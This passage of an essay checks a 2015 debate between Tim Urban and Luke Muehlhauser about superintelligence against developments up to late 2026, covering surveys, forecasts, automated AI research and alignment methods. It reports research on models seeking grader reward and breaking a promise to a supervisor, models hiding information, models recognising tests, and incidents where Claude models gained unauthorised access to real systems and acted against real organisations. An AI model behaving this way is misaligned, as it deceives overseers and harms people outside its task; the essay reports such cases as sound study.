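Urban also reported Kurzweil's prediction that by the 2020s humanity would have advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build almost anything atom by atom. Urban's footnote cites page 281 of *The Singularity Is Near*, but Muehlhauser found that this page isn't about nanotechnology. He also suspected that "approximately zero nanotechnologists" would agree with the forecast, though he had no survey to support this or his similar remark about neuroscientists. Three years of the decade remain, but his doubt about the forecast looks justified. Researchers can move single atoms with a microscope and fold DNA into intricate shapes, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Urban's argument hardly depends on the date, because he expects an ASI to invent whatever nanotechnology it needs, as Turry does.

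The critics of Kurzweil whom Urban had read mostly accepted that the future he predicted was possible if people got safely to ASI. Muehlhauser objected that Urban's example, Bostrom, is himself a famous futurist, and that most AI scientists probably wouldn't share his view. An older poll that Müller and Bostrom reprint gives Muehlhauser some support. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended, 50 of the 123 people who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought it would take more than 50 years. Either answer rules out Kurzweil's singularity in 2045. But the poll doesn't show what those people would have thought possible if ASI did exist, which was the question Kurzweil's critics were answering.

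### How worried the worried are

Urban called the people on Anxious Avenue "nervous" and "tense". Muehlhauser, who worked among them, wrote that many were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He added that others were more hopeful, including a researcher who put the chance of extinction at about 35%. He cited no survey and didn't say how many people he meant by "many".

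AI researchers in general give much lower figures. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average chance of an existential catastrophe was 18% across all groups and 8% in TOP100. A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

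The 2023 question covered all future AI, whereas Muehlhauser's figures are conditional on superintelligence arriving. That difference could explain the gap between 5% and 65% only if the typical researcher thought superintelligence had less than a one-in-ten chance of ever arriving. The TOP100 answers suggest a much higher chance. A better explanation is that people who already worry about AI seek out others who do. At the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone spoke.

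Surveys of safety researchers are scarce. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions about existential risk from AI to about 117 people who worked on the long-term dangers, and 44 replied. The median answers were 20% and 30%, several times higher than the median for AI researchers in general but far below 65%. Muehlhauser's description was probably accurate for MIRI and its friends but much less accurate for the wider camp.

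"Nervous" was already too mild a word for part of this camp in 2015, and it is more so now. More people have since stated alarming numbers in public, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and set no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, and people who speak out are hardly a random sample. One person's change of mind is perhaps more telling. In a 2017 footnote to his reply, Muehlhauser named Paul Christiano as an example of a relative optimist. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers,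 September 2026) reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term".

### Forecasts in late 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. By then, HLMI meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the median date was 2116, although the two events should be nearly the same. The answers depend too much on wording to be precise forecasts.

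The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, is the newest expert survey. It asked in what year more than half of the institute's panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming this happened before 2100. The median expert's answer was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. The TOP100 estimate was also 2050, but for a machine that only had to match typical workers.

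Müller and Bostrom had warned that predictions about AI tend to fall "in 25 years or so", no matter when people are asked. The combined median in their own survey was 27 years away, and the 2023 and 2026 medians were both 24 years away. Stricter definitions explain some of this, but a predicted date that keeps moving later is weak evidence about when AGI will come.

People who run AI laboratories expect it much sooner. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65% (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than outperforming top experts. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, requires AGI to have human-level ability across a broad range of cognition, and expected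 it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). The different definitions explain some of the gap between these dates and 2050, but probably not two decades of it.

Both men have a commercial interest in sounding confident, but company leaders have recently forecast AI progress more accurately than AI experts or superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

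If that pattern continues, Urban's 2040 looks like a better forecast than the TOP100 date of 2050 that Muehlhauser preferred, although 2050 represented the survey more accurately. Urban's 2060 for ASI may also be too late. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

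## Corrections about how AI is built and made safe

The shortest forecasts for superintelligence usually assume that AI will soon do most AI research itself. Urban made a similar assumption in 2015, when he wrote in Part 1 that most models of how to reach AGI involved an AI improving itself. Muehlhauser replied, "They do? Says who?" Whether Urban was right depends on what developers were doing then and what they have done since.

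### Self-improvement as a route to AGI

Muehlhauser expected human engineers to do most of the work, probably until shortly before AGI, and self-improvement to then take AI from AGI to ASI. Urban also claimed in Part 2 that many groups were trying to build AI that could "improve on its own". Muehlhauser said this was true only of ordinary machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by learning from data. He said almost nobody was working on AI that redesigns itself, because it was too far beyond what existed. The one debatable exception he named was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help.

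That was a fair description of 2015, but it no longer fits the leading laboratories. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks and that the company uses huge amounts of computing power to speed up its own research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that these were ordinary business.

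Outsiders can't tell how much faster this makes research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the question using Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Tests are of limited help because, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models score too close to the top of the company's best task-based tests for the results to tell them apart.

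Human engineers built the systems that reached this point, so Muehlhauser described the route correctly. If AGI comes in two or three years, he was also right that AI would take over only "shortly before" it, but if AGI comes in 2050, AI will have been helping to build AI for more than 20 years by then. Urban pictured a program editing its own code, whereas Claude writes code and runs experiments for a successor, and people still lead most of the work. Even so, Urban's guess that AI research by computers was a promising route has held up better than Muehlhauser's "Says who?" would suggest.

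### Neural networks and dead ends

Urban gave artificial neural networks as an example of a design that mimics the brain. Muehlhauser thought they were probably a poor example of the brain-inspired insights that AGI would need, since they go back to the 1940s and resemble the brain only in the most basic sense. A more specific example, he suggested, was temporal-difference learning, a method of predicting future reward. After each step, the program corrects its estimate V(now) in proportion to an error:

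error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine cells in the brain signal a similar error. As Muehlhauser admitted, computer scientists already had the algorithm by then, so they hadn't learned it from the brain.

Every leading AI system in 2026 is a neural network. Muehlhauser could still defend his sentence, because much of the progress came from more data, more computing power and designs that engineers didn't copy from biology. But his readers could easily have concluded that neural networks were outdated, which was already doubtful in 2015. In 2012, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had beaten every rival by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs. Later in the same reply, Muehlhauser named Hinton and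 Sutskever as two AI researchers whose disappearance people would notice.

Muehlhauser also expected the first AGIs to be very alien, since copying human psychology in detail was "almost certainly" not the quickest way to build one. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and they pick up human ways of talking and arguing by doing so. Nobody knows how deep the resemblance goes, but imitating what humans produce has been a faster route than either writer foresaw.

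Urban wrote that each advance in narrow AI "quietly adds another brick" to the road to AGI. Muehlhauser thought most advances would be dead ends that researchers would drop once other methods did better. Machine translation has since provided an example for each view. Google Translate matched phrases statistically until Google replaced that system with a neural network in 2016, and little of the older method survives in today's models. Muehlhauser was probably right about most advances, but the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, was originally a system for translating sentences.

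### Ninety minutes to superintelligence

Muehlhauser objected to Urban's 90-minute leap to ASI, arguing that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world and that learning sometimes has to wait for a slow natural process. He wrote that even a one-second experiment is slow on this scale.

Some arithmetic supports him. If a machine needs each result before it can plan the next test, it can run at most 5,400 one-second tests in 90 minutes, however fast it thinks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general limit. Suppose a fraction s of a project is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, and everything else becomes k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

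1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If waiting takes up a tenth of the project, this factor stays below 10 even when k is ten million, which is Urban's ratio of processor speed to neuron speed.

A superhuman researcher could get around some of this by running many tests at once or by extracting more from data humans have already collected. Mathematics hardly needs experiments, but AI research does, and the most important ones are training runs, which take weeks or months for the largest models. Muehlhauser's objection therefore makes a 90-minute takeoff very implausible, but it doesn't rule out one that lasts several months.

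### Where an AI's goals come from

Urban wrote that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be". Muehlhauser replied that most AI systems had no overall goal. As far as he could tell without seeing Apple's code, Siri followed a long list of rules for answering different commands. One part of it searched for the most likely transcription of the user's words, which is a bit like pursuing a goal, but Siri as a whole had no goal. He expected goals to matter more as AI became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. For example, a Predator drone's operator gives it a destination, and the drone works out how to get there.

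He was right about 2015, and the change he expected has come. Companies now sell AI agents that take an instruction, make a plan and work on it for hours. But developers train these agents rather than program goals into them in Urban's sense. They first train a neural network to predict text, then set it tasks and score its attempts, often with an automatic grader that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests. The training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose what to reward, but the network may learn any habit that earns the reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

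A model might also learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that does what its developers want for as long as the grader rewards what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) and users preferred ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents had these preferences reversed. The researchers then counted how often each copy wrote list comprehensions:

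grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

Using two copies helps rule out the possibility that reading about list comprehensions just makes a model write more of them. The gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

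These models were unfinished and had false information about their graders, so the percentages don't describe any product. But they do show that Urban's sentence was wrong in a way Muehlhauser didn't mention. He said most AI had no goals, whereas o3 had acquired something like a goal that nobody had programmed. o3 was still very different from Turry, which has one goal and pursues it everywhere. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model may show on some kinds of task but not others.

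### What "Friendly" meant

Urban defined Friendly AI as AI that has a positive impact on humanity, so Turry could start out Friendly and later turn Unfriendly. MIRI used the term for an AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes. Turry's goal never included human welfare, so by MIRI's usage it was Unfriendly from the start but at first lacked the power to do harm. Urban makes the same point later in the post, as Muehlhauser acknowledged, but soon after that he again calls the early Turry Friendly "by definition".

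The choice of definition affects what a safety test can prove. If Friendly means harmless so far, an AI that has passed every test is Friendly. By MIRI's definition it might not be, because it might have passed only because it was too weak to do damage or because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both concerns among its limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

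Muehlhauser's rule that a Friendly AI never "turns" holds for a system whose goals stay fixed as its power grows. It fits current practice less well, because the training that makes a model more capable can also change its goals, as it did with o3.

MIRI was already giving up the phrase "Friendly AI" in 2015 because it made people think of C-3PO, the polite robot in *Star Wars*. Its papers at the time used "superintelligence alignment" instead. The field now says "alignment", even for models far from superintelligent.

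### Watching the researchers

Urban feared that somebody could build an ASI unnoticed, because many AI techniques need little money and the work could go on "in the nooks and crannies of society". Muehlhauser agreed that AI projects are much harder to monitor than uranium plants, but he thought it was possible to watch the researchers. He wrote that one could easily list 500 researchers who probably included the best 150 in the world. He cited nuclear physics as a precedent, where a few leading scientists stopped presenting their work and their colleagues guessed that they were building a bomb. Something similar did happen in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

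Muehlhauser added that if Hinton or "even the much younger Ilya Sutskever" went underground, a lot of AI people would notice. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. When Altman returned a few days later, Sutskever almost vanished from public view. People did notice, and "Where is Ilya?" became a running joke online. In 2024 he left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised billions of dollars by the following spring and published almost nothing about its methods.

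So people did notice, but they knew only where Sutskever worked and roughly what he wanted to build, not how far he had got. People also don't know how far researchers who never went quiet have got. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally.

Keeping such a list has also become harder, and sooner than Muehlhauser expected. He thought it might stop being feasible in 30 to 60 years. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 1,800 papers in 2015 and more than 21,000 in 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had hired many recent graduates of Chinese universities, surprised Western observers with a model close to the best American ones. But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drew up a list of top researchers to hire that year, so it was still possible to identify many of them.

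Muehlhauser didn't challenge what Urban said about money, which turned out to be the weakest part of the claim. Leading models now need enormous data centres. Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz reproduces it, includes $500 billion in deals for computing power by Anthropic alone. Watching chips and electricity would probably be a better way to spot a secret frontier project than watching people.

### Bruce and the unhackable Windows

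Urban imagined developers giving an early AI a crude goal to get it working, assuming they could revise the goal for safety later. Muehlhauser thought that revising the goal wouldn't be enough, because most designs that might lead to AGI probably couldn't be made robustly safe with any goal. He illustrated this with a story about Bruce, a computer security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable, or the planet will be destroyed. Bruce says it's impossible because Microsoft designed Windows to be easy to use, compatible with other software and cheap, with just enough security to sell, and nobody can add an "Unhackability Module" at the end. Then he learns that teams outside Microsoft have spent decades on systems designed for security from the start. He adds the necessary features to one of those and finishes just in time.

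As an argument, the story has four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI must be extremely reliable, because one serious failure could be fatal.
2. Nobody can add that much reliability to a system that was designed for other purposes.
3. AI developers are designing for other purposes, such as speed and profit.
4. Designing a safe system from the ground up takes longer than people will have once powerful AI is close.

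If all four are true, somebody has to start on a safe design early, and Muehlhauser presented MIRI as the group doing so.

Computer security gives the argument some support. One of the systems that Bruce discovers, seL4, is a real operating system core, and its builders proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. The original proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, while Windows has tens of millions of lines. But seL4 also weakens the second premise a little. Engineers in a US military research programme fitted it to an existing unmanned helicopter, replacing the foundation of the software and keeping much of the rest. Professional hackers who already controlled one of the onboard systems couldn't reach the flight controls.

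A bigger weakness of the analogy is that the seL4 team could write down exactly what its code had to do, but nobody can write such a specification for acting according to human values. This makes it as hard to design a safe AI from scratch as to add safety to an existing one. Bruce also faces hackers who will attack whatever he builds, whereas an AI with roughly the right goals might help its developers find the remaining faults.

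Paul Christiano's optimism relied on this last possibility. In 2016 he argued that AGI might come from ordinary machine learning, so researchers should find ways to align the systems people were building. He thought people could use AI assistants to help supervise more capable AI, and that an approximately aligned system that accepts correction might become better aligned over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought that methods that work on weak systems would probably fail on much smarter ones, and that humanity might not survive to correct the mistake. On 28 October 2017 Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI two years earlier, amended his reply to call his own view "contentious" and named Christiano and Yudkowsky as examples of the two sides. He wrote that his own models were still "pretty pessimistic", but that he gave substantial weight to the views of more hopeful people, some of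 whom had thought about the problem for longer.

Developers have since followed Christiano's path, building a general model first and then training it to behave well, often with methods descended from a 2017 paper he co-wrote on learning from human preferences. This has worked well enough for everyday use, with models now following instructions and refusing many dangerous requests. Training has also reduced some subtler problems. In tests described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), extra training cut the rate at which o3 took covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, from 13% to 0.4%. However, Højmark and colleagues note that such training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They warn that training against bad behaviour may change only which behaviour a model expects to be rewarded.

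There have been serious failures as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In a separate British test, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards in all these cases. Even so, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)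 blames not only poor security but also alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Urban's Turry story describes the same problem on a vastly larger scale.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. Anthropic had rated that risk "low" as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only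 on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples, missing from the public version, that made the company's monitoring look weaker. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

If the reviewers are right, the last decade hasn't really tested Muehlhauser's argument, which is about AI so capable that any remaining flaw would be fatal. It has shown that safety training can make AI of ordinary design much better behaved, which the Bruce story might lead a reader to doubt. But no laboratory has shown that this training produces the reliability Muehlhauser had in mind.

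In 2015 MIRI was asking what an AGI would look like if its designers cared above all that it behaved well reliably, even while it rewrote its own code. No one has produced such a design. MIRI started with idealised versions of the problem that ignored limits on computing power, which led to respected mathematical work, such as a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. In 2017 it began another line of research, most of which it kept secret, and in 2020 it announced that this had largely failed. By January 2024 MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it prioritised public communication and policy instead. It now campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.
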